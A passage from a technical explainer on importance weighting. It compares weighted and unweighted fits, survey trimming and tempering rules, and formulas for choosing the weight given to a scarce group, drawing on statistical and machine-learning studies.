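Some kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, can approximate almost any function so closely that the distance disappears in the limit, but linear and polynomial kernels and those that represent networks of a fixed width cannot. Gogolashvili and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted fits in a simulation with training inputs centred on 0 and test inputs centred on 1.5. With a Gaussian kernel and a smooth true function, the unweighted fit was slightly better. When the true function was almost a step, weighting helped even with this kernel. A kernel that can approximate a step in the limit may still be too smooth at a given sample size and penalty. With polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 7, the benefit of weighting was clearest for degree 1, a straight line.

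They also found that capping the weights can help when they have no maximum. If the cap rises at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the error can fall almost as fast as it would without any shift.

Two later papers extend these results to spectral algorithms, a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that unweighted versions also reach the best possible rate when the weights are bounded. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) gives guarantees for misspecified models and uses truncated weights when the weights are unbounded. It also points out that Ma and colleagues' result depends on a technical condition that is hard to verify.

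### The dispute among survey statisticians

Survey statisticians have long disagreed about whether to rely on weights or a model. Design-based analysts treat the population's answers as fixed and sample selection as random. Chen and colleagues explain that this approach needs no model of the answers, and that the weighted estimates approach the population value in large samples whatever the answers look like. A design-based analyst who fits a straight line wants the line that a fit to the whole population would give. In the curved example, that is the weighted line with slope 3, even though it describes the curve poorly.

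Model-based analysts use a model to predict the answers of people outside the sample. Their model includes the variables that determined who entered the sample, so it uses the information behind the weights as inputs instead of as multipliers on the loss. Gelman defended this approach in a 2007 essay, *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*. The main difficulty, he acknowledged, is that combining all the relevant variables can produce thousands of small groups, many with few respondents or none. He favours multilevel models, which pull the estimate for a small group towards those for similar groups. The analyst then averages the group estimates, weighting each by the group's known population size.

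The design-based and model-based approaches agree in simple cases. Chen and colleagues show that a model with a separate mean for each group, and no outside information about those means, gives the same estimate as weighting. The approaches differ when a group is too small for a reliable estimate of its own. Model-based analysts then accept some bias to reduce the noise that design-based analysts tolerate.

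Model-based analysts also object that weighted estimators work well only when certain assumptions about the answers hold. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for example, works best when answers are proportional to selection probabilities, an assumption that failed badly for Basu's elephants. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether an estimator implies sensible predictions for people outside the sample. They also describe simulations in which a model with a flexible curve had a lower mean squared error than Horvitz–Thompson when proportionality failed.

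A design-based analyst can reply that the curve may be wrong too, and that the analyst may not be able to tell from the sample. The straight-line example supports this. With 10,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the estimated coefficient of x² has a standard error of about 0.024. If the true coefficient is twice that, a standard 5% significance test misses the curvature about half the time, even though the unweighted line has about three times as much extra error on the target as the weighted line. Weights therefore protect against mistakes that matter but that a test on the data would not reliably detect.

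Some statisticians combine the two positions in an approach called calibrated Bayes. They build a Bayesian model that includes the weighting variables and other features of the design. They then judge the model by whether its 95% intervals would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, which is a design-based standard.

### When weighting lowers both bias and variance

The choice also depends on what the weighting variable predicts. In a 2005 paper, Little and Vartivarian challenged the belief that weighting always increases variance. They distinguished four cases, based on whether the variable predicts who responds and whether it predicts the outcome.

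Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 random people from a large population split evenly into two groups, and about 500 respond. Answers have a standard deviation of 10 within each group. If group membership predicts response, 80% of one group and 20% of the other respond; if not, half of each do. If group membership predicts the answers, the group averages are 30 and 70; if not, both are 50. The pollster weights the respondents so that each group counts for half.

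| The group predicts | Bias without weights | Bias with weights | Standard error without weights | Standard error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Response only | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Both | −12 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

If the group predicts only response, weighting increases the variance without reducing bias. If it predicts only the outcome, weighting removes the effect of chance differences in group size, which lowers the variance. If it predicts both, weighting can lower both bias and variance, but at these response rates the group averages must differ by at least 1.9 times the standard deviation within a group. With a smaller difference, weighting still removes the bias but increases the variance.

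In machine learning, inclusion in the training data takes the place of response, and the group almost always predicts inclusion. The relevant part of the outcome is what the model's inputs do not explain. If a developer adds the group as an input, the group may no longer predict this part. The problem then moves from the last row of the table to the second, and weights that were useful before only add variance.

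### Comparing the weighted and unweighted fits

A developer can begin by fitting the model with and without weights. If the model is correct and only the inputs have shifted, the two fits should differ only by chance. In the curved example, the slopes are 1.31 and 3. With noise of standard deviation 1, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.04, so the straight line must be wrong.

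William DuMouchel and Greg Duncan turned the comparison of weighted and unweighted fits into a formal test for linear regression in 1983. The analyst adds the weight, and its product with each input, to the unweighted regression and tests whether all the added coefficients are zero. With a single scarce group, the weight takes only two values, so this is the same as adding the group and its interactions with the other inputs, which let each input's effect differ between groups. The test therefore also shows which terms the model might be missing.

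Richer models have a drawback too. For the earlier case where the truth is a straight line, the next table shows the average squared error on the target, multiplied by 10,000, for three models that can all represent that line.

| Model | Without weights | With full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.6 | 50.5 |
| Line plus x² | 51.5 | 75.8 |
| Separate value for each x | 101 | 101 |

Adding x² unnecessarily increases the variance about as much as using full weights on the straight line. But if the truth is curved, the unweighted model with x² has an error of 0.005, while the weighted straight line has an error of about 1. A better model removes error that weights would only spread more evenly. In the last row, the weights cancel within each value of x, as they did in the scarce group's own average.

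In *What Are We Weighting For?* (2015), Gary Solon, Steven Haider and Jeffrey Wooldridge recommended reporting both the weighted and unweighted fits and treating a clear difference between them as a warning about the model or the sampling. They also cautioned that weights do not generally recover an average effect when the effect differs between groups. Suppose a treatment raises the outcome by 1 in the common group and by 3 in the scarce one, and that half the common cases but only a tenth of the scarce ones receive it. Counting the groups equally, the target average is 2, but a fully weighted regression that includes the group and allows only one treatment effect gives about 1.5. The regression gives more influence to the common group because treatment varies more there. Adding an interaction between treatment and group lets the developer estimate the two effects separately and then average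 them.

If the weighted and unweighted fits disagree, the developer should add the group, its interactions and any plausible nonlinear terms to the model, then refit it both ways and compare again. If the fits now agree, the unweighted version of the richer model is the better choice. If they still disagree, the model may lack an important input, or the outcome may have influenced which cases entered the data. The weights are then worth keeping until the developer finds the cause.

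Agreement between the weighted and unweighted fits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because 100 scarce examples may not reveal a harmful error, and a large network that fits every training example exactly may hardly respond to weights. The developer should therefore check how large a difference the data can't rule out, as well as whether the test is significant. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) develops tests for more flexible settings using kernel regression with truncated weights. Both the truncation and the roughness penalty bias the fit, according to the paper.

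When the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can use weights between none and full, as Shimodaira proposed. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit the model with several degrees of weighting and average the results. If the model is misspecified, their average performs as well in large samples as the best possible combination of those fits. If the model is correct, a strong enough penalty moves the average close to the unweighted fit.

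## Choosing how large the weights should be

Developers who want something between no reweighting and full reweighting often choose weights by a rule that uses only the group sizes. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes two such rules. Inverse-frequency weighting gives each example a weight of one divided by the number of examples in its group. Inverse-square-root weighting divides by the square root of that number instead, which avoids very large weights. The weight ratio is how many times as much a scarce example counts as a common one. In the running example, it is 99 under the first rule and about 10 under the second. Inverse-frequency weights are the same as full weights here because the two groups are equally frequent in the target.

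Neither rule depends on how noisy the data are, how many parameters the model has or how much the groups differ. Holstege and colleagues worked out a simple case in which all three determine the best weights.

### The best share in a linear model

In the model, the outcome is a linear function of d features plus noise with variance σ². Both groups have the same slopes, but there is a gap between their intercepts. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and have the same distribution in both groups. The developer fits one linear model to everyone without using group as an input, so both groups get the same fitted intercept.

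Let p be the share of the total weight that the developer gives to the scarce group. Setting p to the group's training share, p_train, is the same as using no weights, and setting it to the target share, p_target, applies the full weights.

The bias comes from the intercept. On average, the fitted intercept lies a fraction p of the way from the common group's intercept to the scarce group's. It therefore misses the scarce group's by (1 − p) · gap and the common group's by p · gap. Averaging the squared misses over the target gives

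bias term = [p_target · (1 − p)² + (1 − p_target) · p²] · gap²
= [p_target · (1 − p_target) + (p − p_target)²] · gap².

No choice of weights can remove the first part of the second line, which is the error from using one intercept for two groups. Full weights remove the second part.

The variance comes from all d + 1 coefficients, the slopes as well as the intercept. Each adds σ²/n times the design effect of the weights, so

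variance term = σ² · [p²/p_train + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_train)] · (d + 1)/n.

The bracketed term is the design effect, which equals 1 + (p − p_train)² / [p_train · (1 − p_train)]. The variance is therefore lowest when p = p_train, which means using no weights.

The two terms are both quadratic in p. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best share:

p* = (p_target + η · p_train) / (1 + η), where η = σ² · (d + 1) / [n · gap² · p_train · (1 − p_train)].

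The number η measures how quickly variance grows as p moves away from the training share, relative to how quickly bias grows as p moves away from the target share. When η is close to 0, the best share is close to the target. When η is 1, the best share is halfway between the target and training shares. When η is very large, the developer should hardly weight the data.

More noise and more coefficients raise η, because both increase the variance that weighting amplifies. A wider gap lowers η, because ignoring the scarce group then leads to larger errors. When the group is rare, the remaining factor, n · p_train · (1 − p_train), is roughly the number of scarce examples, so η is approximately the number of coefficients per scarce example, multiplied by σ²/gap².

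### What the formula recommends

Suppose the running example has 100 features and a noise variance of 1. The next table shows the best share for a gap of 1, for a gap of 0.1, and for a data set 100 times as large in which scarce cases are still 1% of the data.

| Examples | Gap | η | Best share for the scarce group | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.02 | 25% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 102 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
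| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 49.5% | 97 |

In the first row there are 101 coefficients and 100 scarce examples, so the best share is about halfway between 1% and 50%. Excluding noise in the outcomes, the expected squared error on the target is 0.50 without weights and 0.51 with full weights, because full weights remove the avoidable bias but add an almost equal amount of variance. At the best share the error is 0.38, of which 0.25 is unavoidable with a single intercept. Inverse-square-root weights would give the scarce group 9% of the weight and produce an error of 0.43, which is lower than with no weights or full weights.

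With a gap of 0.1, the groups are so similar that weighting has almost nothing to correct, and full weights raise the error about 17-fold, from 0.015 to 0.26. With a million examples, 10,000 of them from the scarce group, the variance is small enough for full weights to be nearly optimal.

The size of the common group hardly affects the best share. With 100 scarce examples, the best share would still be about 25% even if there were a million common ones. Doubling the scarce examples to 200, with the usual 9,900 common ones, would raise it to 34%.

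The developer doesn't need to find the best share exactly. In the first row, missing it by five percentage points in either direction adds only 0.005 to the error. The gap is a bigger problem because the developer would have to estimate it from the same 100 scarce examples. That estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the developer could not tell a gap of 0.1 from no gap. The formulas are also large-sample approximations, so 25% is a rough figure when there are more coefficients than scarce examples.

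If the developer adds the group as an input, the unexplained gap falls to zero and the best choice under the formula is to use no weights, as it is for any correctly specified model.

### Other losses

Asiaee and Aryan derived a similar rule for a broad class of convex losses, including logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They proved an upper bound on the target loss that is again the sum of a bias term and a variance term. The share that minimises the bound lies between the target and training shares and moves towards the training share when the scarce group is small.

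Their formula replaces the gap between intercepts with the difference between the two groups' average gradients, evaluated at the best parameters for the target. This measures how much the groups differ in which way they would move the parameters. If the difference is zero, the same parameters suit both groups and the unweighted fit is best.

The bound contains constants that are hard to know, and the share that minimises an upper bound may not minimise the loss. Asiaee and Aryan therefore suggest trying 11 evenly spaced shares, from the target share to the training share. The developer keeps the share with the lowest target-weighted loss on held-out data, then refits the model on all the data.

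In one of their tests, women made up 1% of the training data and half of the test data, the same shares as in the running example. They predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. With 1,000 training examples, about ten of them women, accuracy was 82.3% without weights, 81.8% with full weights and 82.4% with the tuned share. Full weights also did worst with 200 and 500 examples. Tuning avoided the loss of accuracy from full weights but gave no clear gain over using no weights, as one would expect with so few scarce examples.

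Tuning helped more when the scarce group was less rare. In a test on predicting which defendants would reoffend, Black defendants made up 10% of the training data and half of the test data. Accuracy rose from 65.2% without weights to 66.8% with the tuned share.

### Tuning several weights at once

With two groups there is only one share to choose, so a short list of candidates is enough. With four groups there are three shares to choose, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Holstege and colleagues instead search with gradients, in a two-level procedure.

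The procedure first divides the data at random into a training part and a validation part. The inner level fits the model to the training part with the current group weights. The outer level measures the fitted model's loss on the validation part, using full importance weights so that this loss estimates the loss on the target. The procedure then changes the group weights in the direction that lowers the validation loss, rescales them to add up to one and refits the model. It starts from full weights and, after 100 or 200 rounds, returns the weights that gave the lowest validation loss. The drawback is that the validation examples cannot be used to fit the model.

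The difficult step is working out how a small change in a group weight changes the validation loss, since the weight affects that loss only through the fitted parameters. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the fitted parameters. A small change in a weight makes the gradient slightly nonzero, and the parameters must move to return it to zero. By the implicit function theorem, that move is the change in the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the training loss's curvature matrix, with the sign reversed. Calculating it takes little computation for a small model but a lot for a whole network, because the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter.

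The same procedure can target the worst group if the outer level minimises the largest group loss on the validation data. The usual method, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains every parameter of the model to lower the worst group's training loss, which makes overfitting easy when that group is small. The procedure here uses the worst group's validation loss only to set the few group weights, and trains the model on an ordinary weighted loss.

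### Tests on images and text

Holstege and colleagues tested the procedure on Waterbirds (the bird photographs described earlier), CelebA and a version of MultiNLI. Their MultiNLI data had 50,000 sentence pairs, with 638 in the smallest group. They adapted a pretrained network to each task and then refitted only its last layer, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's features.

The table compares full weights with tuned ones for the ordinary weighted loss. It shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, on test data in which every group counts equally.

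| Data set | Average, full weights | Average, tuned weights | Worst group, full weights | Worst group, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 92.0 | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| CelebA | 90.5 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | 84.0 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 76.1 |

The weights were tuned for the average, yet the worst group gained more.

They also tuned the weights of four other methods. Two of these discard examples from the larger groups, one targets the worst group directly, and one, called Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. Across all five methods and three data sets, tuning significantly improved the measure it targeted in 12 of 15 comparisons at the 10% level, and in eight at the 5% level. If tuning had no effect, one or two of the 15 would typically be significant at the 10% level by chance. Only five gains exceeded one percentage point,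 and the largest was 5.61 points, in worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds.

The same method lost 3.7 points on CelebA, where the search had not improved worst-group accuracy even on the validation data. The gradient steps had therefore found no better weights than those on the method's own short list of candidates. Tuning for average accuracy can also hurt the worst group. For one of the methods that discard examples, it left average accuracy on CelebA almost unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 83.3%.

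The theory predicts that tuning matters most when the scarce group has few examples, and tuning did help more consistently on Waterbirds, the smallest data set, than on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues tested this by repeating the CelebA comparison for the ordinary weighted loss with only a fraction of the data. The gain from tuning peaked at about a tenth of the original data and fell again at a twentieth. They suspect that the validation set, which would have held only about eight blond men by then, had become too small to choose weights reliably.

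Tuning the weights also made the result on Waterbirds less sensitive to the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Such a penalty is another way to reduce variance, so better weights can partly make up for a badly chosen penalty strength.

The gains in accuracy show that full weights were often not the best choice. The best weights may sometimes have been larger rather than smaller, because the search can also raise a group's weight.

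### When weights should exceed the inverse-frequency ratio

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, made the opposite recommendation for a different problem. They studied a classifier with two classes, one of them scarce, and looked for the weight ratio that minimises the higher of the two classes' error rates.

In their model, the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction, and the two clouds have different centres. The developer codes the labels as −1 and 1, fits a linear function to them by weighted least squares and classifies by the sign of the result. Stromberg and colleagues let the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together, with the ratio δ = d/n fixed somewhere between 0 and 1. They found that the two classes have equal error rates when the weight ratio is

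π_common/π_scarce + (π_common/π_scarce − 1) · δ / (2π_scarce − δ),

where π_common and π_scarce are the shares of the two classes in the training data. The first term is the inverse-frequency ratio, and the second is an addition that grows with the number of features. The formula simplifies to

(2π_common − δ) / (2π_scarce − δ) = (common examples − d/2) / (scarce examples − d/2).

With 100 features, the running example gives 9,850/50, or 197, which is twice the inverse-frequency ratio.

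The increase compensates for overfitting. Least squares sets the intercept so that the weighted training errors of the two classes cancel. But a model with many features partly fits the noise in its training examples, so its errors are smaller on them than on new cases. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) describes this gap as one way models with many features depart from classical theory.

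The equations of Stromberg and colleagues imply that, when the class errors are equal, each class takes up half of the model's capacity to fit noise. In the running example, the 100 scarce examples take up the equivalent of 50 parameters, which halves their training errors. The other 50 are spread over 9,900 common examples and hardly change those examples' training errors. A scarce example therefore has only half the influence on the intercept that its weight would otherwise give it, so the developer has to double the weight to restore the balance.

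The formula holds only if δ is less than 2π_scarce, which means fewer than two features per scarce example. In the running example, the ratio rises to 393 with 150 features and grows without bound as the number of features approaches 200. With more than 200, the model can fit the scarce examples so closely that no finite weight makes the two error rates equal, and the worst-class error keeps falling as the weight grows.

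Equalising the two classes' errors also does not always minimise the worst-class error. The proof that it does assumes that raising the scarce class's weight always lowers that class's error and raises the other's, which can fail when the classes are far apart. For the running example with centres four standard deviations apart, solving the equations gives a scarce-class error of about 4.7% at ratios of both 99 and 197, while the common class's error rises from 2.9% to 4.7%. Stromberg and colleagues note that well-separated classes need smaller weights, although their errors are small anyway.

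### Tests with small retraining sets

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by refitting the last layer of an image network on small samples. On CelebA, the task was to recognise straight hair, which appears in 21% of the pictures. They also used pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, with 9% airplanes and 91% trucks. They repeated each test ten times with different samples.

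They did not use the full number of features, because most of the network's features carried almost no variation. They counted the independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, which came to three for CelebA and two for airplanes and trucks. The formula then gives these ratios:

| Task | Examples | Inverse-frequency ratio | Ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight hair | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
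| Straight hair | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Airplanes and trucks | 90 | 10 | 11 |
| Airplanes and trucks | 20 | 10 | 21.5 |

With 20 examples, the larger ratio gave a much lower worst-class error for straight hair than inverse-frequency weights did. For airplanes and trucks, the formula predicted the best ratio quite well, although a sample of 20 contained only one or two airplanes and the results were noisy. With 1,000 CelebA pictures, neither ratio was the best. The paper suggests that the likely cause is a small difference between the retraining and test data, or poor generalisation.

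A test with deer and horses agreed with the limit. The smaller class made up 17% of the data, and the features had nine effective directions. A sample of 20 therefore has only three or four examples of that class, which is fewer than the formula requires. The two error rates did not meet at any ratio up to 60.

These results support the direction of the correction more than its exact size, which depends strongly on how the developer counts features. The network's last layer had up to 512 features, and counting all of them would put even the sample of 1,000 CelebA pictures beyond the formula's limit. The correction becomes negligible if the developer counts only three. In the running example, the recommended ratio falls from 197 to about 100 if only three of the 100 features matter. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that the 99% rule is a heuristic.

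### Why the recommendations differ

For the running example with 100 features, the first result gives a weight ratio of 33, inverse frequency gives 99 and the second result gives 197. The two results differ partly because the first minimises average squared loss on a known target, while the second minimises the error on the worst class. Each model can also be solved for the other's aim, here with a gap of 1 in the linear model and class centres two standard deviations apart in the classifier.

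| Model | Best ratio for the average | Best ratio for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with two intercepts | 33 | 99 |
| Classifier with two clouds | about 97 | 197 |

In both models, aiming at the worst group calls for a ratio two to three times as large as aiming at the average.

The rest comes from the models. In the linear model, the features contain no information about the group, so both groups share one intercept even though their correct intercepts differ. Extra weight can only move the shared intercept towards the scarce group's, and it makes all 100 slopes noisier. In the classifier, the features indicate the class, and a single threshold can work well for both classes. Weights are needed mainly to put the threshold in the right place, which overfitting makes harder.

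The equations of Stromberg and colleagues can separate these two effects. The next table uses the same class centres. Its last column shows the error rate in both classes if the developer keeps the fitted slopes but moves the threshold until the two rates are equal.

| Weight ratio | Scarce-class error | Common-class error | Average error | Error in both classes after moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
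| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 18.7% |
| 33 | 45% | 5% | 25% | 19.2% |
| 99 | 27% | 15% | 21% | 20.5% |
| 197 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22.0% |

Without weights, the classifier assigns every case to the common class, but its slopes are the most accurate of the four. Larger weights improve the threshold but make the slopes worse, which is the same loss of precision that Holstege and colleagues found. In this model, an unweighted fit with a corrected threshold therefore beats the best weighted fit. A developer would need some examples of the scarce class held out of training to find that threshold, because the training errors are misleadingly small.

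To predict a quantity or a probability at a known target mix, the developer should start below full weights and tune the scarce groups' share of the total weight on held-out data, especially when the model has about as many parameters as there are scarce examples. If the groups barely differ after accounting for the model's inputs, the best share may be close to the training share.

Inverse frequency is a better starting point for a classifier when the label defines the scarce group and performance on the worst class matters most, but the developer should also try larger ratios. If there are enough scarce examples to set the threshold separately, milder weights with an adjusted threshold are worth comparing with both.

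## Capping, shrinking and calibrating the weights

A developer can tune one group's share of the weight on held-out data. Survey agencies usually have a harder task, because their data contain many different weights and they have to use one set of weights for hundreds of questions. So they start from full weights and modify them by rule.

Henry (2011), in *Weight Adjustment Methods and Their Impact on Sample-Based Inference*, describes a US health survey in which the weights of 10,348 people ranged from 1,225 to 152,162, a factor of 124. Some large weights are mistakes. Henry cites a business survey in which firms with wrongly recorded sizes got such large weights that they made up 20% to 30% of an estimated total. Capping is easy to defend there because the full weights were wrong, but it is harder to defend when a weight is large because the group really is scarce.

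### Capping and redistributing

Chen and colleagues describe the most common form of trimming. The analyst picks a cap, often a multiple of the mean weight, and lowers every weight above it to the cap. The analyst then multiplies all the other weights by one constant, so that the total stays the same:

constant = (total weight − number of capped cases × cap) / (sum of the uncapped weights).

If this pushes other weights over the cap, the analyst repeats the procedure.

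In the running example, the mean weight is 1. A cap of 10 reduces the weight of each scarce example from 50 to 10, so the group's total weight falls from 5,000 to 1,000. Keeping the mean at 1 then requires multiplying each common weight by a constant, 9,000/5,000 = 1.8, which raises it from 0.505 to 0.909. The effective sample size rises from 396 to 5,500, but the scarce group's share of the weight falls from 50% to 10%.

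Suppose the developer wants the average outcome on the target, and outcomes have standard deviation σ within each group. The capped estimate is then biased by 0.4 times the gap between the two group means. It has a lower mean squared error than the fully weighted estimate only if

0.4² · gap² + σ²/5,500 < σ²/396,

which requires a gap of less than about 0.12σ. The next table gives the same threshold for other caps.

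| Cap | Scarce group's share | Effective sample size | Capping helps if the gap is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 396 | – |
| 25 | 25% | 1,467 | 0.17σ |
| 10 | 10% | 5,500 | 0.12σ |
| 5 | 5% | 8,609 | 0.11σ |
| 1 (equal weights) | 1% | 10,000 | 0.10σ |

The estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.10σ, so a cap of 10 helps only when the groups are so similar that their difference could hardly be detected in the data. A 14-fold increase in effective sample size is therefore not evidence that the estimate has improved. The largest gap at which the cap helps also shrinks as data accumulate, and is 0.012σ with a million examples, 10,000 of them scarce.

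At the threshold, the formula for the best share, applied to a single mean, gives the scarce group about 30% of the weight. The mean squared error is then about 40% lower than with either full weights or a cap of 10.

Some analysts don't redistribute the excess weight, which leaves the scarce group with 1,000 of a total of 6,000, or 17%, instead of the 10% it has with redistribution. If weights vary within the scarce group, the analyst can redistribute the excess inside it. In the Daybreak poll, the pollsters could have cut the young man's weight from 30 to 10 and spread the other 20 over the remaining Black respondents. He would have held a thirty-sixth of the group's weight instead of a twelfth, and the group's share of the sample would not have changed. That would have met Kapteyn's objection that trimming leaves the sample short of African Americans. Redistributing within the group doesn't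 help in the running example, because all 100 scarce examples have the same weight.

### Rules for setting the cap

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of schoolchildren, used a cap that depends on the spread of the weights. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, set out the steps:

1. Compute the mean of the squared weights, multiply it by 10 and take the square root. This is the cap.
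2. Lower every larger weight to the cap and scale up the others to restore the total.
3. Recompute the cap from the new weights, and repeat until no weight exceeds it.

The factor of 10 is a convention. It limits each case to 10/n of the sum of squared weights, which appears in Kish's formula.

The rule works as intended on a single stray weight. If the man in the Daybreak poll had a weight of 30 and the other 2,999 panel members had equal weights, the rule would cut his weight to about 3.2 and raise everyone else's by less than 1%. In the running example, repeating the rule removes nearly all of the correction, because the large weights belong to a whole group and not to a few odd cases. The first cap is 15.9, but lowering 100 weights reduces the mean square so much that the next caps are 5.7, 3.5 and 3.3. The scarce group's weights settle at 3.24, which leaves the group with 3.2% of the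 total weight.

Other rules set the cap using the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of the weights. Potter and Zheng tested caps at the median plus four or five times that range. These caps hardly varied from sample to sample, whereas the NAEP cap depended on the largest weight in the sample. But in the running example 99% of the weights are identical, so the interquartile range is zero, the cap equals the common group's weight, and the rule would remove the weighting entirely.

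None of these rules uses the outcomes, so none can tell how much bias a cap causes. The statistician Frank Potter proposed in 1988 to estimate the mean squared error at each possible cap and choose the lowest. For one outcome, Chen and colleagues give the estimate as

(capped estimate − full estimate)² − variance of the full estimate + 2 · covariance of the two estimates.

The squared difference alone would overstate the squared bias, because the two estimates also differ by chance. The other terms correct for this and add the variance of the capped estimate. A survey with many outcomes needs a compromise. Henry reports that Potter tried 20 trimming levels on several outcomes, ranked the levels for each outcome and chose the one with the best average rank.

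With one scarce group, the method has little data from which to estimate the bias. In the running example, it relies on the same 100 scarce examples that make the fully weighted estimate noisy, so its estimate of the bias is noisy too. It would choose a cap of 10 over full weights whenever the observed gap between the group means was below 0.16σ. If the true gap were 0.2σ, this would happen about a third of the time, even though the capped estimate would have 2.6 times the mean squared error of the fully weighted one.

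### How trimming performs

Little, Lewitzky and Heeringa (1997) assessed the weights of the National Comorbidity Survey, which studied psychiatric disorders in the United States between 1990 and 1992. The weights corrected for unequal selection within households, new housing, nonresponse and differences from known population totals. They changed the estimated prevalence of disorders only modestly but greatly increased the variance unless the analysts trimmed them. Trimmed weights worked well when combined with poststratification, which rescales the weights in each group so that their sum matches the group's known population size.

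Trimming was fairly safe in that survey because the weights made little difference to the estimates. If an estimate barely changes between equal and full weights, trimming to somewhere between the two is unlikely to add much bias. This reasoning would not apply to an outcome on which the heavily weighted people differ from the rest. Little and colleagues recommended that similar surveys monitor the added variance and thought alternatives to trimming were worth exploring.

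Potter and Zheng tested how the effect of trimming depends on the outcome. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 US census tracts, with each tract's chance of selection proportional to its population, and estimated five characteristics of the tracts. Each of four trimming rules reduced the average design effect from 1.35 to about 1.22. Variance fell for the three characteristics that were only weakly correlated with the weights. For the other two, trimming could raise both the variance and the mean squared error. The number of residents aged 45 to 64, for example, had a correlation of −0.67 with the weights, because tracts with few people have large weights and small counts. The untrimmed weights were already efficient for such counts, much as they were for the auditor's sales totals.

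Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of ten estimators of the population mean across 23 simulated scenarios. In each, they generated populations of 20,000 and drew samples of 200. Selection usually depended on a size variable known for everyone. The scenarios differed in how the outcome related to size, how unequal the weights were and whether there were outliers. The trimmed estimator capped weights at three times the mean weight, redistributed the excess and repeated this until the weights stopped changing.

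Trimming did well when the outcome was unrelated to the weights, and in one scenario with outliers where the average outcome did not depend on size. Overall, it ranked in the middle group, along with the untrimmed Hájek estimator. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator and its outlier-resistant version had the largest errors on average, although they did well when outcomes were nearly proportional to the selection probabilities.

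Regression-based estimators did best. One kind fits a straight line from size to the outcome, predicts the outcome for the whole population and corrects the result with the sample's weighted prediction errors. Another replaces the line with a flexible curve and lets the noise vary with size. The curve had the lowest average error of the ten estimators. It also gave the best balance between keeping 95% intervals narrow and having them contain the true value often enough, with poor results in only five of the 23 scenarios, four of which involved outliers.

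The simulations favour regression in one respect, because the variable that determined selection was also the only predictor of the outcome. A developer whose only extra information is group membership would gain nothing by switching from weighting to regression, since separate group means give the same estimate as weighting. Regression helps when other inputs explain differences within the groups.

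Two alternatives to a plain cap also take the outcome into account. Winsorisation caps the product of weight and outcome, so a large weight on a small outcome can stay unchanged. The equivalent in training would be capping the product of weight and loss. Jean-François Beaumont's 2008 smoothing method predicts the weights from the outcomes and uses the predictions as the new weights. The weights all become equal if the outcomes contain no information about them, and stay the same if the outcomes predict them perfectly. Henry warns that a wrong model of the weights can flatten them too much, and in the 23 scenarios smoothing was in the same middle group as trimming.

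### Tempering

Shimodaira's intermediate weights are the importance weights raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives the full weights, and α = 0 gives equal weights. In the running example, α = 1/2 gives the inverse-square-root weights.

With a single scarce group, tempering and capping both just set the ratio between two weights. The cap of 10 leaves weights of 10 and 0.909, a ratio of 11, and an exponent of 0.52 gives the same ratio. The methods differ when there are many distinct weights. A cap makes all the largest weights equal and preserves the ratios among the rest, while tempering preserves the order of all the weights but moves every ratio closer to 1, including ratios that were not a problem.

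Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*, chose the exponent by its effect on the effective sample size. Quasars are bright, distant galactic centres whose redshift indicates how far away they are. Astronomers know the redshift precisely only for quasars with a measured spectrum, and these differ from the many candidates known only from images. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups and converted its probabilities into importance weights. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 already capped the weights at 99.

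The astronomers used the weights to evaluate models rather than to train them. With full weights, the 13,538 test quasars had an effective sample size of about 220, or 1.6% of the total. The astronomers therefore looked for an exponent for the weights that would keep the effective sample size at 30% of the total, and found it to be about 0.36. If well calibrated, the 90% intervals from one model, FlexZBoost, would contain the true redshift 90% of the time.

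| Weights | Coverage of the 90% intervals | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88.3% | 0.3 points |
| Tempered, α ≈ 0.36 | 84.2% | 0.7 points |
| Full | 79.4% | 2.9 points |

The tempered weights give an estimate with a quarter of the standard error. It shows the problem clearly but probably understates it, because it measures performance on a population somewhere between the measured quasars and the candidates. The estimate is good enough for comparing models, but less so for telling astronomers how far to trust the intervals.

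The 30% target is also based only on variance. In the running example, it would give an exponent of 0.64 and a 16% share for the scarce group, however much the groups differ.

### Truncated weights in reinforcement learning

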